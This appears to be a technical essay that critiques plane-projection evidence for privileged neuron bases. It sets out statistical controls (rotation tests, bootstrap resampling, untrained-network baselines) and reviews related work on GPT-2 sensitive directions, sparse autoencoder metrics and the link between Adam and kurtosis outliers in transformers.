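*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that the first 16 principal components of CIFAR-10 hold about 72% of its variance, while all those after the first 512 hold about 2%. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), the variance of the j-th component falls roughly as j to the power −1.35 between the 11th and the 200th, so the 200th has about one-fiftieth the variance of the 11th.

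A random map to 24 dimensions can't even this out. The 16 strongest components span only 16 of the 24 dimensions. The other eight contain a third of the variance in a round cloud, but here they would contain only about 9%. (Dividing each pixel by its own standard deviation would change these figures somewhat.)

A single component can stretch the cloud visibly. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) found that the difference between dark and bright images accounted for about 24% of the variance in a set of cropped object photographs. If these images were centred and passed through a random linear layer, the outputs would have about nine times as much variance along one random direction as along a typical perpendicular direction. They would form a streak with bright images towards one end and dark images towards the other. By the same argument about the two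 largest coordinates, the streak would usually appear near a diagonal, but with patches on both sides of the origin.

*Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) describes a theorem that random projection makes elongated Gaussian clouds rounder. The theorem holds only up to a limit on eccentricity, the ratio of a cloud's longest axis to its shortest. For 3,072 input and 24 output dimensions, that limit is about 6, up to an unspecified constant factor. The last 1,024 principal components of CIFAR-10 hold 0.02% of its variance, so its eccentricity is at least 480.

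Off-centre data may explain why Bird still saw slight diagonal structure in some isotropic networks trained on standardised photographs. Bird judged the structure to be statistical because it was already present at initialisation. Training therefore can't be its original source, but it could be a real elongation of the cloud in a random direction.

Whitening, which removes correlations as well as differences in variance, would give the inputs equal variance in every direction. Bird considered it but found that the covariance matrices had no inverse. Whitening only the components that vary would be possible, but it would greatly magnify the weakest ones. In CIFAR-10, the 1,024 weakest components would then supply a third of the variance. Whitening the 24-dimensional representations would avoid most of this problem, but it would also erase any real differences in variance between neurons.

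Later layers can acquire an offset even when the inputs have none. With standard normal inputs, for example, ReLU's outputs have a positive mean, which puts about 32% of their squared length in a shared direction. The next random layer maps that direction to a random one. *Initial Guessing Bias* shows that this happens at every layer when the activation function's average output isn't zero. Tanh's average output is zero for inputs distributed symmetrically about zero, so it doesn't create an offset in this way.

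### How standardising affects the trained network

Bird standardised the data for most of the appendix results but not for the main figures, so that the findings would not appear contrived. The narrow beams in networks with ordinary tanh appeared either way. They tended to be slightly more concentrated without standardisation, which Bird attributes to differences in training.

Such differences are expected because Bird standardised the autoencoder's target images as well as its inputs. Training minimised the mean squared error over all pixels, so pixels that vary more count for more when the images are raw, but all pixels count equally when the images are standardised. The two networks therefore learn different tasks, and comparing their plots can't isolate the effect of the offset.

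For an untrained first layer, subtracting the average representation is simpler than centring the inputs and has the same effect, because W(x − μ) = Wx − Wμ, where μ is the mean input. Researchers can do this to the stored representations of any network without retraining it. They can conclude less from it in a trained network, because zero is a special value for elementwise functions such as tanh and ReLU, and subtracting the mean can move vectors off an axis or onto one. Plotting the representations before and after subtraction would show which patches depend on the offset.

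That comparison would help interpret one of Bird's main figures, in which networks with an isotropic version of Leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero) show slight alignment. Bird attributes this to the off-centre data and points to smoother plots from networks trained on standardised images. The explanation is plausible, but those networks were also trained on a different task. Subtracting the mean from the original networks' representations would test the explanation without changing the weights.

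Bird also argues that the artefact can't explain the difference between ordinary and isotropic tanh, because it affects both equally. This holds at initialisation, when both kinds of network draw their first-layer weights in the same way. During training, however, the weights and biases can change the offset, and may do so differently under the two activation functions. For instance, a tanh network might rotate the shared mean onto an axis while an isotropic network leaves it where it started. The resulting alignment would be a real effect of the activation function, but it would concern one direction shared by all the images. This is a much weaker finding than separate groups of images gathering on separate neurons.

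## Controls and the question each one answers

A cloud of points can be off-centre in a direction unrelated to the neurons. Such a cloud looks highly unusual compared with a Gaussian ball, but usually looks ordinary compared with randomly rotated copies of itself. Both results are correct because the two comparisons test different null hypotheses.

### No preferred direction, or no special basis

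The stronger hypothesis is that the cloud has no preferred direction. To simulate it, an investigator keeps the length of every representation but gives each one its own random direction, which breaks up any clusters. Bird's plots of Gaussian samples are close to this control, but their lengths come from a Gaussian instead of a network.

The weaker hypothesis is that the neuron basis is no more special than any other. To simulate it, the investigator applies a single random rotation to the whole cloud. This preserves clusters, distances and angles, and changes only the cloud's orientation relative to the neuron axes.

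Independent random directions and a common random rotation both give each vector a uniformly random direction. Any quantity that adds up contributions from separate vectors, such as the number of points in a plot, therefore has the same average under both, but its spread can differ greatly. With independent directions, 60,000 vectors in 24 dimensions give 1,861 points on average, with a standard deviation of 129. A common rotation moves all the vectors together, so the count varies far more if they share a direction. The off-centre cube typically gave about 170 points, which is 13 standard deviations below the average for independent directions but unremarkable for a common rotation.

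### The rotation test

The weaker hypothesis leads to a simple test:

1. Before looking at the plot, choose a statistic T that is large when representations align with the axes. One example is the number of near-axis vectors, with each vector counted once.
2. Compute T for the original representations.
3. Draw a random rotation, apply it to every representation and compute T again with the same settings. Do this B times.
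4. Report p = (1 + number of rotated values at least as large as the original) / (B + 1).

The random rotation comes from applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure to the columns of an n × n matrix of independent standard normal numbers. Half of the matrices produced this way include a reflection, which doesn't affect a statistic that ignores signs.

The test works because, if the hypothesis is true, the original cloud is a copy of some fixed cloud under a random rotation R. The other copies then have rotations Q₁R, Q₂R, …, Q_BR. These B + 1 rotations, including R, are independent and uniformly random, so the original value of T is no more likely to rank highest than any of the others. The chance that p is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. With B = 999, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

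The 1 in the numerator stands for the original cloud. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), which proves when such p-values are exact, includes the original data by adding the identity, the transformation that changes nothing, to the random ones. Software often leaves out the 1. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), note that this omission makes most published permutation p-values too small by about 1/B and allows some to be exactly zero.

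A small number of random draws, B, limits how strong the evidence can be but does not invalidate the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Bird's comparison of a privileged basis with one random basis corresponds to B = 1, for which p can't be lower than 0.5.

### A single cluster in both tests

The tests can give different results for the third cloud in the opening section, which consists of a Gaussian ball and a tight cluster at distance 5 containing 10% of the points. Suppose there are 60,000 points and 24 neurons, and let T be the largest absolute value of any neuron's average activation.

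The centre of this cloud lies 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from the origin, in the direction of the cluster. The largest coordinate of a random direction is typically 0.44, so T is about 0.22.

With independent directions, each neuron's average activation has a standard deviation of 0.004, and the largest of the 24 averages is typically about 0.009. None of the 999 simulated clouds would come close to 0.22, so p = 0.001. With a common rotation, the centre stays 0.5 from the origin and only its direction changes. About half of the rotated clouds have a T above 0.22, so p is about 0.5.

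The rotation test would give p below 0.05 only if the cluster lay within about 54 degrees of an axis. For a cluster exactly on an axis, p would be 0.001, because random rotations almost never bring it that close. One tight cluster can therefore be strong evidence about the basis if it lies close enough to an axis.

A uniform cube fails both tests because its basis is special. Each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, but either kind of randomisation brings the average to about −0.14. Alignment with the cube's faces lowers kurtosis, so the test has to count randomised values at least as small as the original.

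The choice of T matters as much as the choice of null hypothesis. If T were the number of near-axis vectors, the cloud with the single cluster would usually pass even the independent-directions test. The cluster would most likely miss every axis, and the Gaussian part would supply about 20.5 near-axis vectors, which is within one standard deviation (4.8) of the expected 22.8. A high p-value shows only that this statistic did not detect a difference, so the cloud may still not be round.

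### Ready-made tests of uniformity

The Rayleigh test is a standard test of whether directions are uniformly distributed on a sphere. It rescales every vector to length 1, then multiplies the squared length of the average vector by nN, where n is the number of dimensions and N is the number of vectors. For uniform directions, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The cloud with the single cluster gives about 14,400, well above the 5% cutoff of 36 for 24 dimensions.

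Two equal clusters on opposite sides of the origin cancel in the average, so the Rayleigh test misses them. The Bingham test detects them by comparing the average squared coordinate in different directions. But both tests can miss even perfect alignment. If every vector lay exactly on one of the 24 axes, with equal numbers at each of the 48 ends, the average vector would be zero and the average squared coordinate would be 1/24 in every direction.

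Neither statistic changes when the cloud rotates. Using either as T in the rotation test would make every rotated value equal the original, so p would always be 1. These tests can reject the hypothesis of no preferred direction, but they can't link the preferred direction to the neurons.

### Rotation tests on trained networks

Researchers who compare networks neuron by neuron already use common rotations. *Soft Matching Distance* describes a version that rotates the axes gradually from the original basis to a completely random one. Image classifiers matched better in their original bases than chance would predict, even when they had different architectures or were trained on different data sets.

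For language models, de Varda and colleagues averaged results over ten random rotations for each comparison. They also used the kurtosis of a linear readout's weights to measure how many neurons it relies on when it predicts a linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Kurtosis is high when a few neurons carry most of the weight. All 12 models had sparser readouts in the original basis than after rotation.

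Ten rotations can't give a rank-based p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. For the kurtosis, de Varda and colleagues instead set the threshold at the average of the ten values plus 1.96 standard deviations. This is reasonable if the rotated values roughly follow a normal distribution. The same rule would be unsafe for the number of points in a plane-projection plot, because ten rotations of a lopsided cloud would probably miss the rare crowded plots and make the threshold far too low.

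In most of the models, the first token of a sentence, and sometimes the last, had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest. Including these tokens inflated the results, so they were left out. A few extreme vectors can therefore make a rotation test significant, so the test is worth repeating without the longest ones.

### Resampling vectors instead of points

The rotation test shows whether the axes are unusual for a given cloud. The bootstrap estimates how much a sector's count would change with a new sample of inputs. It randomly draws N representations with replacement from the original N, rebuilds the plot, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting counts is the estimate of the sampling error.

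Each draw must take a whole vector with every point it produces. Resampling individual plotted points would treat the copies of a near-axis vector as separate observations. For an arm in the 24-neuron simulation, this would give a standard deviation of about 15 instead of the true 51. A test at the 5% level using that smaller value would flag 56% of arms in a cloud with no preferred direction. The same test would flag about 6% on the diagonals, where few points are copies.

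Resampling vectors can make the arms look steadier than they are, because if the original sample contains no near-axis vector, no bootstrap sample will contain one either. In a layer of 32 neurons, the original sample would lack such a vector in 38% of plots. Data with near-duplicate images also require drawing each family of similar images as a unit.

### Weighting points by their multiplicity

One possible way to remove the repetition is to give each point a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of planes in which its vector appears. Every vector that appears at all then contributes a total weight of 1.

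The cost is that the average plot is no longer round. Points on an axis have a weight of 1/23, while points on a diagonal nearly always have a weight of 1. For 60,000 vectors from a Gaussian ball in 24 dimensions, numerical integration gives these expected totals:

| 45-degree sector centred on | Unweighted points | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| an arm | 233 | about 28 |
| a diagonal | 233 | about 205 |

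The weighted plot has a dark cross along its axes even though the cloud has no preferred direction. A reader would naturally mistake the cross for anti-alignment. Weighting replaces an occasional random patch with a false pattern that appears every time.

A weighted plot needs its own null distribution. The investigator can apply the same weights to simulated or rotated clouds and compare each sector's total with the total expected for that sector. Dividing the plot by the average simulated plot removes the cross, but the relative error is still larger on an arm of the cross than on a diagonal.

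It is simpler to count each near-axis vector once, without weights. If 60 extra representations lay close to one end of one axis, they would raise this count by 12.5 standard deviations.

### How a random baseline misled researchers on GPT-2

Choosing the wrong kind of random control can change a conclusion. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim pushed internal activations of the language model GPT-2 towards either other real activations or random ones, and measured how far they had to move before the model's predictions changed. Pushes towards real activations changed the predictions over shorter distances, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions that carry meaning.

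Heimersheim had already avoided the poor baseline of uniformly random directions. These had much less effect than directions based on random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a uniformly random direction is unlike almost any that occurs in the model.

The better baseline was also flawed because each push from an activation x towards a target y has direction y − x, which partly removes the original activation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead used the difference between two activations other than x. With this change, real and random activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim later added a note to the first report that baseline effects might largely explain its finding about sensitive directions.

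Sparse autoencoders approximate an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Puzzlingly, replacing an activation with this reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than a uniformly random change of the same size. When Lee and Heimersheim compared the reconstruction errors with the new baseline instead, the errors no longer looked abnormal, although the comparison still varied between layers.

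Plane-projection plots have the same problem. Replacing the points with independent random directions removes the cloud's offset, unequal variances and clusters along with any alignment, so a difference from that baseline could come from any of these. Rotating all the points together removes only their relation to the neurons.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Testing an untrained network answers a third question, whether a pattern was present before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for an explanation that a method produces even for a network with random weights. The term comes from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

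The paper tests probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a layer's activations. Probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing, but no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

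The comparison measures what training adds. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and random layers preserve much of that information.

The result depends on which weights the experimenter randomises. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. The baseline kept the trained word embeddings of the language model Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Randomising the embeddings too would have lowered the baseline and made the later layers appear to add information that was already in the embeddings.

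In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of the Pythia models, then had another language model describe each learned feature. The descriptions often predicted the features' activity about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones. When they replaced the word embeddings with random noise, the prediction scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that the randomised networks were passing on structure from the text.

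However, features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained model's activations and 84% on a random one's, but the scores for automatic descriptions differed only slightly. The failure that Heap and colleagues found is therefore partly due to the metric.

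*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines. It rejects a more common control, shuffling a concept's values across positions. Shuffling destroys the concept's smoothness, so every smooth concept looks significant. Giving each representation an independent direction similarly makes every cluster look significant.

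An untrained network is a useful control for plane-projection plots because it has the same architecture and receives the same images. If its plot already shows a diagonal patch, training didn't create the patch. But one untrained network provides only one random draw. In a first layer with independent Gaussian weights, redrawing the weights many times gives a full null distribution, since every rotated version of the resulting point cloud is equally likely.

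A change during training doesn't show that the basis is special, because training can place clusters in arbitrary directions. Running the rotation test before and after training is more informative. De Varda and colleagues did this for pairs of Pythia models at five sizes. The original axes' advantage over rotated ones averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the advantage therefore came from training, and the largest increase came late.

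### Comparing networks from different seeds

The choice of baseline also helps explain an apparent disagreement about whether separately trained networks develop similar neurons. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random seeds and reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. Except in the narrowest networks, the matched neurons were less correlated between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. They concluded that training does not lead to a unique basis.

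*Soft Matching Distance* reaches a more favourable conclusion by comparing the original axes with rotated ones. The results are compatible because trained neurons can resemble each other less than untrained neurons do, but more than random mixtures of trained neurons do.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a network depends on its basis. They randomly rotated the output of a layer just before its activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. This shows that the basis directions matter for the computation, but not that representations cluster along them.

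A neuron's role may differ between runs, so a comparison across seeds should test whether clusters consistently lie on axes, not whether the same cluster lies on neuron 7's axis each time.

### Which control exposes which cause

Each table entry describes what happens to a suspicious pattern if the cause at the top of the column produced it. "Exposed" means the control shows that the pattern isn't evidence of a special basis.

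| Control | Repeated points | Shared mean | Selection | Real alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directions | exposed | missed | exposed if the search is repeated | detected |
| Common rotation | exposed | exposed | exposed if the search is repeated | detected if strong enough |
| Centring | missed | exposed | missed | may weaken or move |
| Split halves | exposed | missed | partly exposed | survives |
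| New training seeds | exposed | partly exposed | exposed if the criterion is fixed | recurs |
| Untrained network | exposed with many draws | exposed if present before training | exposed if the search is repeated | absent before training |
| Removing the suspected cause | exposed | usually exposed | exposed if the search is repeated | disappears |

Comparing split halves fails to reveal a shared mean because both halves come from the same network. In the single-cluster cloud, the centre of each half lies about 0.5 from the origin, and sampling error shifts it by only about 0.03, so the patch appears in the same place in both halves.

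New seeds don't solve this if the only check is whether the patches are diagonal. Each network starts with different weights and sends the shared mean in a different direction, so the exact position of the patch changes. But a shared mean in a random direction usually looks diagonal in the planes where it is most visible, so five networks could easily produce five diagonal patches and appear to replicate the result. A rotation test on each network would avoid this mistake, because the rotated copies would usually have diagonal patches too.

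Centring removes the shared mean but not the 23 copies of each near-axis vector, and it doesn't correct for the number of neurons or planes someone searched. It can also hide real alignment, because if nearly all the representations lie in one cluster on an axis, subtracting their average moves the cluster to the origin.

To account for selection, the investigator has to repeat the search on every simulated or rotated cloud. Split halves would not expose the chance match between a neuron and the classifier that separates French from English. To test that match, the investigator rotates the classifier's direction and finds the best-matching neuron again after each rotation. Checking only the originally chosen neuron would make the match look far rarer than it is.

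The rotation test covers the most causes, but it can miss weak or broad alignment, especially when the cloud has a few dominant directions and the statistic varies greatly between rotations. It also can't identify what made the basis special, because an elementwise activation function, the Adam optimizer and a few extreme inputs could all give the same p-value.

To find what causes the alignment, the experimenter has to change the suspected cause and retrain the network, as Bird did by replacing ordinary tanh with isotropic tanh. Patches of alignment that arise by chance should be about as common in both groups of networks, while alignment caused by the activation function should appear in only one. Centring the representations in both groups guards against differences in how training has shifted their means.

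## Evidence of alignment that survives the controls

Bird's main experiment varies only the activation function in autoencoders that reconstruct CIFAR photographs through a layer of 18 neurons. Five networks use elementwise tanh and five use isotropic tanh. Bird plotted the layer before training and at stages up to 125 epochs, or passes through the data. All five elementwise networks developed dense, narrow beams. Most beams lay along the axes or the diagonals, though some lay at other angles, and one network had beams only on the diagonals. The isotropic networks kept broader, rounder clouds.

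### What the isotropic networks control for

A trained isotropic network is equivalent to a randomly rotated copy of itself, so these five networks provide the same control as the common rotation in the rotation test.

Unless the code has a bug, any alignment in an isotropic plot is due to chance. The plotted layer is h = Wx + b, and the next layer receives Vf(h), where f is the activation function. For any rotation R, replacing W with RW, b with Rb and V with VRᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged, because isotropic tanh satisfies f(Rh) = Rf(h) and the next layer still receives VRᵀRf(h) = Vf(h). The gradients rotate in the same way, and so do the updates of momentum gradient descent, the training algorithm used here. The initial weights came from a normal distribution and the biases started at zero, so the rotated starting point is as likely as the original. Training is therefore equally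 likely to produce any rotated version of the final cloud.

With elementwise tanh, the argument works only if R reorders the neurons or changes their signs.

Before training, the two groups have the same distribution of plots, so repeated points and off-centre data affect both equally at this stage. No activation function comes before the plotted layer, so the beams can't be a direct effect of tanh's limited range, which confines its outputs to a cube.

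If the activation function made no difference and five of the ten networks happened to have beams, the chance that they would be exactly the five elementwise ones is 1 in 252. This is a rough guide, because Bird judged the plots by eye and knew which group each network belonged to. But the contrast recurs in most of the other experiments.

In a deeper version with three latent layers, beams in four of the five elementwise networks drifted during training and settled on the axes. The plotting method doesn't change between epochs, so it can't explain this movement. The isotropic versions also formed more clusters than before, but mostly away from the axes.

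### How a later function shapes an earlier layer

An activation function can influence the layer before it through the gradients. Suppose the network trains on a single image x, and let g be the gradient of the error with respect to the activation function's output. Bird calculates that one step with learning rate η changes the representation by

Δh = −η(‖x‖² + 1) J g,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. This counts only the changes to the plotted layer's own weights and biases.

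For elementwise tanh, J multiplies coordinate i of the gradient by 1 − tanh²(hᵢ). If two neurons have activations of 2 and 0.2, the multipliers are 0.07 and 0.96, so equal gradients on both neurons move the second activation about 14 times as far as the first. For isotropic tanh and a vector h of the same length, J multiplies the part of the gradient along h by 0.07 and the part perpendicular to h by 0.48, whichever way h points.

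The axes thus affect training through J. The formula doesn't predict whether representations will gather on the axes, on the diagonals or somewhere else, and Bird leaves that question open.

### What the point counts establish

The number of plotted points in the elementwise networks rises a hundredfold, to about 200,000. Bird concludes from this rise that a "great majority" of representations align with the visible structure, but the count alone can't establish this.

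In a layer of 18 neurons, a near-axis vector appears in 17 planes, and no vector can appear in more. The 200,000 points could therefore come from as few as about 11,800 distinct representations. That is 20% of the 60,000 images Bird gives as the size of the training set, or 24% of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's standard training set. The points could also include all 60,000 images. For example, 8,750 representations near an axis and 51,250 that each appear once on a diagonal would give 200,000 points.

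Diagonal vectors alone cannot quite account for the number of points in the plots. If a vector appears in four or more planes, those planes must all share one axis, and the neuron on that axis must hold at least 42% of the vector's squared length. Without such vectors, 60,000 images could give at most 180,000 points. At least some representations therefore seem to have one dominant neuron.

The total also allows a rotation test without simulation. Over random bases, any cloud of 60,000 vectors in 18 dimensions gives 12,300 points on average. That average would be higher if more than 6.2% of bases gave 200,000 points or more, so a single network would reach 200,000 by chance at most 6.2% of the time. Three independently trained networks would all reach it by chance at most about 0.02% of the time. These limits apply however lopsided the clouds are, so the high counts are good evidence of a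 special basis if several networks reached them. Bird describes 200,000 as typical but doesn't list the count for each network.

The mismatch between the isotropic counts and the prediction for this width remains even if the networks used only the standard 50,000 images:

| Neurons | Expected from 50,000 images | Expected from 60,000 images | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10,300 | 12,300 | about 2,000 |
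| 24 | 1,550 | 1,860 | not given separately |

At 18 neurons, the reported figure is about a fifth or a sixth of the expected number.

It is also unclear whether the counts were taken before or after Bird reduced the number of points. To save computing time, Bird drew only a random N^0.9 of the N projected points in each plot. The text describes the counts as samples that met the threshold, which suggests that they came before this reduction. If they came after it, the original 200,000 would have been about 776,000 points, from at least 45,700 representations, and "great majority" would be justified. The original isotropic count would then have been about 4,700, still well below the prediction for 18 neurons.

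The cut also makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. A plot with 100 times as many projected points as another shows only 63 times as many after the cut.

### Changing the width and depth

With standardised photographs and layers of 18, 24 and 32 neurons, the isotropic plots became sparser as the layer widened, while the beams in the elementwise networks became denser. The pass-rate formula already predicts sparser plots, with a fall from 12,300 points to 123 over this range. A cloud confined to a few dimensions would give the same numbers on average over random bases. The sparsity is therefore little evidence about capacity, though Bird takes it as a sign that isotropic representations fill the whole space and suggests that such networks could store much more information.

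The elementwise result is more informative because it goes against this trend. But at 12 neurons, some elementwise networks gave even fewer points than the isotropic ones, which Bird interprets as representations avoiding the axes.

The results for depth are less regular. With one extra block (an activation function and another linear layer), the elementwise plots were sparse and mostly anti-aligned. Networks with two extra blocks had clear beams on the axes, and networks with three had beams on both the axes and the diagonals. In another set of networks with three extra blocks, the first layer's plot was nearly empty for three of the five elementwise networks, but the next layer showed aligned structure in all five. The threshold can hide many kinds of cluster, so the empty plots are not evidence for or against alignment.

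Even clear beams can't show how many neurons are involved, because one neuron's cluster can appear on two arms of a combination plot. Two clusters at opposite ends of a single axis could therefore fill all four arms. Bird suggests that elementwise networks form clusters in about 2n directions, one for each end of each axis. The overlay alone can't confirm this, but counting the near-axis vectors separately for each neuron would.

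### Leaky ReLU and its variants

Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative activations by 0.01. Its isotropic version multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and subtracts 0.99 from the length of longer ones, without changing any vector's direction. Unlike tanh, Leaky ReLU has no upper limit on its output, so a similar result would be hard to attribute to tanh's limit.

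There were also two sign-symmetric variants, which treat positive and negative activations alike. These are useful because they resemble Leaky ReLU in shape but share tanh's symmetry. The table describes the typical patterns in the first latent layer when the images were standardised:

| Activation function | Changes of basis that preserve it | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise tanh | reordering and sign changes | beams on the axes, often in opposite pairs |
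| Leaky ReLU | reordering only | two opposite beams on one diagonal |
| Sign-symmetric Leaky ReLU | reordering and sign changes | beams on the axes, faint in some networks |
| Isotropic versions | every rotation | smoother clouds |

The sign-symmetric variants produced patterns closer to tanh's than to ordinary Leaky ReLU's. This supports Bird's view that a function's symmetry helps determine where clusters form.

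The diagonal beams under ordinary Leaky ReLU are weaker evidence of a special basis than the beams under tanh, because a streak caused by correlated pixels would usually look diagonal too. The isotropic networks received the same pixels without forming such narrow beams, so the activation function probably sharpened the streak. But it could have done so without turning the streak towards any particular combination of neurons.

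Bird argues that Leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all its coordinates are positive, so training stretches the cloud along the direction in which all neurons are equally active. But in an 18-neuron layer, the threshold hides everything within 29 degrees of that direction. The visible beams must come from representations dominated by two neurons.

The explanation predicts that the beams should lie on the rising diagonal, where both neurons have the same sign. If ten networks each had a beam in a random direction, all ten beams would fall where the signs match only about once in 1,000 times.

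### Alignment that follows a rotated basis

Bird's earlier work with SRM tested the activation function in another way, by rotating its basis. If b₁, …, bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors, the function

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

applies tanh along those directions instead of the standard axes. In Bird's comparison of a random, a standard and a privileged basis, the clear peaks followed this rotated basis. This rules out explanations that depend on how the computer stores or numbers the neurons, because those would favour the standard basis.

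The flat graph for the random basis adds little evidence of alignment, because a cone of this size in a random direction contains 0.8 images on average for any cloud of 10,000 test images in 10 dimensions. The evidence comes from the peaks in the privileged basis, and a related experiment shows how unlikely such peaks are.

That experiment used a network with 24 neurons, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In some planes the oscillation reached about 90% of the data set, so a single cone around one privileged direction must have contained about 90% of the images. The 48 cones around the ends of a random basis's axes together contain an average of 0.000002% of any cloud, so fewer than one random basis in 40 million could contain 90% in its cones.

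This is very strong evidence that the privileged basis is special, but it doesn't show that different images gather on different neurons. The cones around the axes don't overlap, so if one cone holds 90% of the images, the other 47 share at most 10%. Off-centre data could put most of the images in one cone. Bird rescaled the pixels to between −1 and 1, intending to centre them, but most MNIST pixels are black, so their average is still about −0.74. This gives the images a shared direction, which training may have turned onto a privileged axis.

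The mean SRM curve doesn't show whether the representations form one large cluster or many small ones. Let F be the fraction of representations that fall in any of the 48 cones. Each cone belongs to the same number of planes, so the four peaks of the mean curve have an average height of F/48, however the representations are divided among the cones. The mean curve can therefore match the reference curve even if nearly all the representations lie on one axis.

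Representations sometimes avoid privileged directions. Bird also built functions around n + 1 equally spaced directions, like those from the centre of a triangle to its corners. Small networks with these functions were consistently anti-aligned, while larger ones were aligned.

No one other than Bird appears to have published a replication of the plane-projection results. Bird's 2026 paper develops isotropic functions further, using them to add and remove neurons during training, but it isn't an independent test. The independent evidence for special axes comes from other networks and other measures.

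### Kurtosis in a transformer

One such measure is the kurtosis of a representation, which is high when a few neurons account for most of its length. For a vector x with n coordinates, it is

K = n Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)².

The usual definition of kurtosis first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which makes almost no difference for a random direction in a wide layer. K ranges from 1, when all the neurons are equally active, to n, when only one is active. If k neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, K = n/k. A vector on a diagonal between two axes therefore also has a high kurtosis, n/2, so the measure can't distinguish alignment from anti-alignment.

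For a random direction, the expected value is close to 3 but slightly below it. Write a vector of n independent standard normal numbers as ru, where r is its length and u is its direction. The two are independent, so

E[xᵢ⁴] = E[r⁴] E[uᵢ⁴].

The left side is 3. Since r² has mean n and variance 2n, E[r⁴] = n² + 2n = n(n + 2), which gives E[uᵢ⁴] = 3/(n(n + 2)). Adding up n such terms and multiplying by n gives

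E[K] = 3n/(n + 2).

This is 2.77 for 24 neurons and 2.995 for 1,280.

Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis in their 2023 study of the residual stream. Their transformer had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They ran it on 131,072 tokens and counted any value with an absolute value above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one outlier.

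The average kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same representations. A single outlier can greatly raise the kurtosis. If one coordinate is 20 times the typical size of the other 1,279, the kurtosis is about 74.

Averaging over many tokens does not necessarily remove chance deviations. In 1,280 dimensions, the kurtosis of one random direction has a standard deviation of 0.14. If every token had its own random direction, the average over 131,072 tokens would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0004. But if all the tokens pointed in the same direction, they would have the same kurtosis, and the standard deviation of their average would still be 0.14. Real tokens fall between these extremes.

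In a wide layer, a high average kurtosis is very unlikely to arise by chance, whatever the shape of the cloud. For any cloud in 1,280 dimensions, the average kurtosis in a random basis has a mean of 2.995 and a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so an average of 10 would occur in fewer than one random basis in 2,500. With only 24 neurons, the standard deviation can reach 0.75, and a moderately high average could easily be chance.

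A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a special basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that the measure would not detect one in which each feature's activations followed a Gaussian distribution.

### Tracing the effect to the Adam optimiser

The residual stream's outliers needed a different explanation from Bird's beams, because the transformer's layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues replaced the normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that doesn't, and the high kurtosis remained. They then randomly rotated the weights of a trained model with the new version. This barely affected its performance, which was evidence against the idea that the model needed particular axes to avoid rounding errors.

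The most informative test added fixed rotations to the network during training. When every layer used the same rotation to read from and write to the stream, the stream's kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. It stayed high in the coordinates that the layers used internally and in which the computer stored the weights. When each read and write used a different rotation, the effect almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so the outliers seemed to be a side effect of training. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, but Elhage and colleagues did not train a model without it.

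Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this makes all the updates nearly equal in size, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1), about 27 degrees away from the gradient. Rotating the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them makes the step follow the gradient exactly. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step in both cases.

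In a direct test in 2024, a 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam on simple children's stories reached a kurtosis more than 100 above the Gaussian value of 3. When the same model was trained by gradient descent with momentum, its kurtosis stayed close to 3 throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This supports Adam as the cause in a small model but doesn't rule out other causes in larger ones.

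Later work looks at how the choice of axes affects what Adam learns:

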